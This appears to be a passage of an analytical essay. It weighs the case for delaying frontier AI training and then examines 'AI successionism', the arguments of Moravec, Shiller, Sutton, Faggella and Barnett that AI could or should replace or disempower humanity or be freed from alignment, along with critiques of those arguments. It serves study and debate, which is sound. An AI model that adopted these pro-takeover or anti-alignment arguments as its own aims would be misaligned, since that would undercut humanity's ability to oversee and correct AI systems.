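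President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also disagreed with it. Amodei shares part of this concern. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. But he thinks the United States has time for some caution. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A delay of 12 to 18 months would use up all of it, so it would require either China's cooperation or export controls that slowed China just as much.

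The other argument for speed is that people suffer while they wait for the benefits AI could bring. Amodei himself moved from biology to AI because he expected AI to produce treatments faster. OpenAI adds that automated researchers could help solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI. If so, delaying all AI research would also delay safety research. Exempting safety work, as Anthropic does, avoids some of this delay, but each company then decides which work counts as safety.

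The disagreement depends on how many deaths advanced AI would prevent and how much a delay would reduce the risk of disaster. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a six-month delay in getting it would mean roughly 500,000 more deaths. The delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than about 0.006 percentage points, even without counting future generations. The death toll from waiting could be higher, because AI might cure many other diseases. It could also be lower, because new drugs need years of trials and doctors could keep using existing AI during a delay at the frontier.

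People who think a delay would reduce the risk at all will usually find that it passes this test. Others think a delay would increase the risk because less careful developers would take the lead, so they see no reduction in risk to weigh against the lost lives. Their argument gets weaker as more developers wait together and can check on one another.

The benefit also depends on what developers do with the time. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. If those teams find nothing that changes how the company trains its next model, the six weeks will have made very little difference.

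## Whether a peaceful end to human dominance would be a loss

The case for slowing AI down assumes that humans should survive and stay in charge. Some people who work on AI reject this and support succession, in which AI systems replace humanity as the main bearers of civilisation. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended an invitation-only symposium on the idea in New York in September 2025. The dispute goes back to at least 2015, when Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over.

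It is often hard to tell what supporters of succession want. In October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.) *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) points out that many people who want posthumans to take over expect to become posthumans themselves. Whether replacement would be a loss is harder to judge if the heirs were never human, because uploads would at least carry on the memories of particular people.

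### Three ways human dominance could end

People use "replacing humanity" for at least three outcomes: humans live well with less power, humans dwindle by choice, or machines kill them.

Barnett calls the first "peaceful human disempowerment". Humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making falls, perhaps to a very low level, but without violence or catastrophe. Humans keep their rights and share the world with AI systems. He would not call it peaceful if the machines stole people's property or heated the atmosphere until nobody could survive. Humans therefore end up worse off relative to AI systems, but not in absolute terms. He compares them to the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, many of whom grew richer by investing in industry even as their class lost its dominance.

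In this outcome, people lose the power to govern themselves. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a big AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He doesn't want this, but he thinks it much better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that even the optimistic visions of such a future leave little room for self-determination. The AI researcher Richard Sutton is less troubled, since most people have never had any influence over nuclear weapons or even over their own governments. That is true of individuals, but citizens have sometimes joined together and removed a government, and they couldn't do that to a superintelligent ruler.

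Some people would welcome the loss of control. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that humans should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change as they think about morality. The proposal applies only once these systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. Testing them would be unusually difficult because their values are supposed to change after the tests.

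In the second outcome nobody dies early, and people who are never born can't miss their lives, so the loss falls first on those who are alive. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would lose its point if they knew that humanity would die out soon after them. The pace matters too. If each generation were half the size of the last, eight billion people would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to disappear, and their descendants could change their minds for most of that time. If one whole generation had no children, humanity would be gone in about a century, and after a few decades nobody would be young enough to reverse the decision.

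The victims of the third outcome lose everything. The main arguments for succession don't support that outcome, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some supporters explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. But over drinks after the New York symposium, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if humans didn't survive at all. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on because AI systems had learned from human writing.

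### Machines as children

Moravec expected machines to take over after humanity's comfortable retirement, and he didn't regard this as a defeat. In a passage quoted by The Futurist, he says that intelligent machines will grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values, so we can see them as "children of our minds". When a Wired interviewer in 1995 raised the prospect of humanity's demise, Moravec rejected the word. In his answer, preserved by Elon University, he said the robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents' generation. He added that robots were much more likely than biological children to bring us back to life.

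The comparison assumes that machines descend from us, that they share our values, and that a generation that leaves such heirs has not really ended. The first premise is true in a loose sense. The second is a forecast, and it fits badly with Moravec's own expectation that free machines in space would redesign themselves and eat their weaker neighbours. The third may hold for a generation but may not hold for a species. When parents die, their children carry on a human life that the parents would recognise, with childhood, friendship and old age, whereas machine heirs might have none of these.

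Moravec doesn't list consciousness as a premise. In the same interview, he imagined customers buying a robot that merely "claims it's conscious". But parents who learned that their child had never felt anything would hardly think the family was flourishing, so the comparison to children probably holds only if the machines are conscious.

### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes the most explicit argument for human extinction in his paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He starts by assuming that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, ageing and hopeless desires. He calls the possibility of conscious machines integral to his argument.

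He adds the moral principle that people should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations if they can do so while sacrificing comparatively little themselves, even if this changes who will exist.

The last clause deals with a well-known puzzle. If a country keeps burning coal, different couples will meet and have children at different times, so the people who live in the hotter world of 2200 would not have existed under a cleaner policy. They can't complain that the coal made them worse off, but most people still think the policy is wrong. Shiller argues that if it is wrong to choose a worse future for a small gain, there is a similar reason to choose a better one at a small sacrifice. Many philosophers deny this symmetry because they think it is wrong to create miserable people but see no duty to create happy ones. Shiller replies that nearly every large policy does some harm in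 the distant future, so a morality that gave no weight to future benefits would forbid almost all of them.

From these premises he concludes that, once artificial creatures can live much better lives with fewer resources, humans should arrange their own extinction. He rules out force and suicide. Humanity would end through people having artificial offspring, or through each generation being much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether this is a duty and accepts that people may have a right to natural children. In a footnote, he considers a stronger thesis "about as plausible", that humans should also end all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures.

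### Sutton on inevitability

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, thinks succession will happen whether or not people want it. He gave his reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, so nobody can decide for everyone how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
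3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

None of these steps requires machines to be conscious. They also don't show that succession would be good, and Sutton accepts that it could turn out badly. His first premise would fail if countries formed a singleton or made a binding agreement on AI. The fourth premise is plausible between species, as humans' power over chimpanzees suggests, but an intelligent system could also hold power on behalf of an owner.

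His reasons for welcoming succession are different. He divides the history of the universe into four great stages: dust, stars, life and designed beings. He thinks humans should be proud of starting the fourth, and says we can choose whether to treat AI systems as our offspring or recoil from them. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), he recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

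Patel replies that kinship settles little, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of them. He would rather raise AI systems as good parents raise children, teaching them values such as honesty without planning their lives. Sutton doubts that people can agree on universal values, but he wants any change to be voluntary. He has also argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. Unlike the argument about inevitability, this one holds only if people can wrong machines.

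### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who organised the New York symposium, thinks AI should take over only if it is a worthy successor. According to Vox's report of his talk, he said the capacity for experience and moral value may be the rarest thing in the universe. He compares it to a flame, and humanity to one torch that carries it. A worthy successor would need to have this capacity too, spread it much further than humans can, and create forms of bliss and value that we can't imagine. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarises the conclusion as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

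This argument requires machines to be conscious. The cosmologist Martin Rees states that condition in the title of his interview with Faggella on the podcast The Trajectory, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Hanson adds a different test in another episode, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*. He fears that humanity is losing its ability to adapt and that a more adaptive culture will replace it. But adaptiveness is about survival, so a successor could easily pass Hanson's test and fail Faggella's.

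### Barnett's case for freedom

Barnett argues for AI autonomy but doesn't call for humans to die out. Salib and Goldstein defend legal rights for AI systems as a safety measure, and Barnett also thinks the systems could deserve them. He points out that we let children grow up, gain legal freedom and become powerful. If an AI system has the same mental capacities as a human, he doesn't think being non-biological is a good reason to refuse it the same freedom.

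Barnett asks what we would think of "aligning" a genetically engineered person with her parents. The law would protect her from abuse, but she would exist to serve them, and if she developed a harmless wish of her own, they could rewrite her mind. Most people would find this horrifying. Barnett thinks much AI research treats machines the same way. He agrees that caution is sensible, because people know far more about how children turn out than about how AI systems do, and he would give AI systems freedoms gradually.

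Whether this requires consciousness depends on which beings matter morally. Barnett leans towards the view that a being matters if it has meaningful preferences, even if it can't feel pleasure or pain as we do. He also expects advanced AI systems to be conscious, since consciousness seems to be widespread among animals and probably has a function. If preferences without any feeling aren't enough, the engineered daughter is a poor comparison for a machine that feels nothing, since her case is horrifying largely because she can suffer.

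### Objections and the premises they attack

| Premise | Who relies on it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will be conscious | Shiller and Faggella, and probably Moravec and Barnett | Nobody knows how to tell |
| Better lives should take the place of worse ones | Shiller and Faggella | People now living have claims of their own |
| Humans can't improve enough, or use too much | Shiller | Humanity has a valuable future, and its upkeep may be small |
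| Humans would go willingly | Shiller, and Sutton as a hope | A small minority could refuse |
| The heirs will stay as good as they were at first | Moravec, Shiller and Faggella | Competition may change them, and nobody could undo the choice |

There is no agreed test for machine consciousness. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) claims that a machine without a central nervous system can never feel anything. That would settle the matter if it were established, but whether feeling depends on biology is the point in dispute. Shiller replies that if artificial parts did what neurons do, the machine would act as we do, and we would be under considerable pressure to think it felt as we do. This argument is stronger for a close copy of a brain than for a system built on other principles.

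We also can't learn whether machines are conscious just by asking them, because they are under pressure to answer one way or the other. Jan Kulveit observes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that companies often instruct their models to deny being conscious, while chatbot characters that claim to be conscious are better at winning people's help.

Uncertainty of this kind favours waiting, though it doesn't show that replacement would be wrong. Suppose a human future is worth 1, and a machine future is worth 10 if the machines are conscious and nothing if they aren't, with an even chance of each. Replacing humanity now is then worth 5 on average. If people could settle the question within a century and then choose, the average would be 5.5. In a future that lasts a million years, the delay would reduce that value by about 0.01 per cent. Waiting is still slightly better even if the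 chance of consciousness is 99 per cent.

If nobody can ever settle the question, humans and machines could still share resources. Shiller is right that people take a lot to support and that farming covers much of the Earth, but the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If machines can live in space, ending humanity would barely increase the energy available to them. His principle applies only when people can greatly improve the future, so it would not support ending humanity in that case. He comes close to conceding this when he allows for small human communities for the sake of diversity. His argument is therefore a much stronger case for giving most resources to happy machines than for human extinction.

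### What living people can claim

Even if machines were conscious and happier than us, they might not deserve to take our place. *Superhuman Moral Standing* asks whether some beings could deserve priority over humans, the way a human life has priority over a frog's. If pleasure is what matters morally, a machine capable of far more pleasure than us might deserve that priority. But people who would save a child before a frog don't usually conclude that frogs should die out.

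If populations are judged by their total happiness, replacing humans with machines can count as an improvement. *Eigenism* (2026) adapts the philosopher Derek Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion", according to which a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. If eight billion people each have a wellbeing of 100, and 100 trillion AI systems each have a wellbeing of 0.01, the machines have the larger total. *Eigenism* answers that individuals carry most moral weight when they bring something irreplaceable to a community, so large numbers of interchangeable machines add little. It measures this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a group. If any one of a thousand copies could do a job alone, each gets a thousandth of the credit. This avoids the conclusion that the machines' larger total makes them the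 better population, but the Shapley value is hard to accept as a measure of moral worth, because having 999 duplicates wouldn't reduce a copy's pain.

A simpler objection, published in Vox, is that value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to humans. Shiller would call this a bias like racism. But parents who refuse to exchange their daughter for a cleverer and happier child claim only that she is theirs, not that she is worth more than other children. Similarly, people could refuse to give up humanity's future and still owe conscious machines decent treatment.

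Voluntary extinction requires practically everyone to agree, and to go on agreeing. If 99 per cent of humanity decides to have no children and the other 1 per cent has just enough to replace itself, humanity continues with about 80 million people. If the dissenters instead have three surviving children per couple, the population returns to eight billion after 12 generations. Anyone who wants to be sure of extinction therefore has to pressure those who refuse. This supports Kulveit's claim in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery.

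Kulveit also argues that people living now have no right to make this choice for all the humans who might come later. This is less convincing, because if humans who would never exist have claims, so do the machines that would never exist if humans kept everything. His stronger argument is that people could still become much wiser, individually and together. But a wiser humanity might still choose to hand over to machines, so this is a reason to postpone the choice more than to rule it out.

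### Whether the heirs would stay worthy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked whether good values can survive competition at all. He separates the workers from the values that direct them. A parent who hires a security guard to protect her children doesn't have to be strong herself. Similarly, humans could become useless as workers while AI systems continued to successfully pursue human values.

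Carlsmith then distinguishes two dangers. One is an arms race, which leaves everyone worse off than they need to be, so everyone has a reason to agree to stop. The other is that some values put those who hold them at a disadvantage, though usually they don't. Someone who wants a galaxy full of happy people can copy the methods of a rival who wants it full of paperclips, differing only in what they do with the resources at the end. But a being that wants only to expand might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted to use that galaxy for something couldn't copy this, and no treaty would help, because expansion is all the other side wants.

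Descendants of kind, conscious machines could therefore turn into something that nobody would have chosen as an heir. Preventing this would mean either limiting growth or stopping such values from arising, and Carlsmith finds it frightening how much control this would require. He also thinks the result might be less bleak than it sounds, because beings that build spaceships have to be intelligent, and consciousness may come with any mind that can reflect on itself. A future run by humans would face the same danger from competition, but if humans had already died out, they couldn't step in when their heirs began to change.

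### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit's main criticism of succession is that ideologies supporting it can be expected to spread whether or not they are true, because they comfort the people who build AI. Most of these people know the arguments that advanced AI could be disastrous, but they want to think of themselves as good. The prospects of obsolescence and catastrophe are also distressing. An ideology that presents replacement as noble or inevitable removes all this discomfort and makes the builder a hero. Such ideologies can draw on existing ideas, including contempt for human failings, the comparison of machines with children, and claims about the direction of history. Way of the Future, an attempt at a religion, included worshipping a godhead based on AI in its stated aim.

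This is a plausible account of why the view attracts people in AI companies, but it can't show that the view is false, and Kulveit says he is setting aside whether it is true. The same method can be used against his own side, since people who want to use machines without guilt have a strong motive to believe that machines feel nothing. He seems aware of this, since he considers it unsound to flatly deny that AI systems could matter morally. His account is more useful as a warning to be suspicious of any conclusion that excuses one's own work.

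### A last generation without children

Suppose all eight billion people freely decide not to have children. They live long, happy lives among machines that they built and love, and the last human dies peacefully. The machines go on composing music, exploring space and caring for one another for millions of years.

Shiller, Faggella and Rees would count this as a success if these heirs are conscious and live much better lives than ours. Moravec would see the human family as having continued. The last humans might also be spared the emptiness that Scheffler describes. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such beings could give our lives more meaning, because human-like lives would continue after us. Since everyone agreed, the objections about consent don't apply. But every human life that could have followed would still be lost, along with everything that only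 humans would have cared about. The heirs would have gained almost nothing from this loss, because the resources of space were available to them. A world with both humans and their heirs would have been better, and Barnett's peaceful disempowerment would have allowed one.

If the heirs behaved in exactly the same way but felt nothing, Shiller, Faggella and Rees would see the success as close to the worst possible disaster, because nobody would be left whose life could go well. On Barnett's preference view, the machines' achievements might still have some value, though it is hard to say for whom. Sutton's four steps and his four stages of the universe would not change, which suggests that they describe what may happen but not whether it is worth wanting.

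The last humans are equally happy in both versions because they believe the same thing about their heirs. In the second version they are wrong, and after they die, nobody is left who could discover the mistake.
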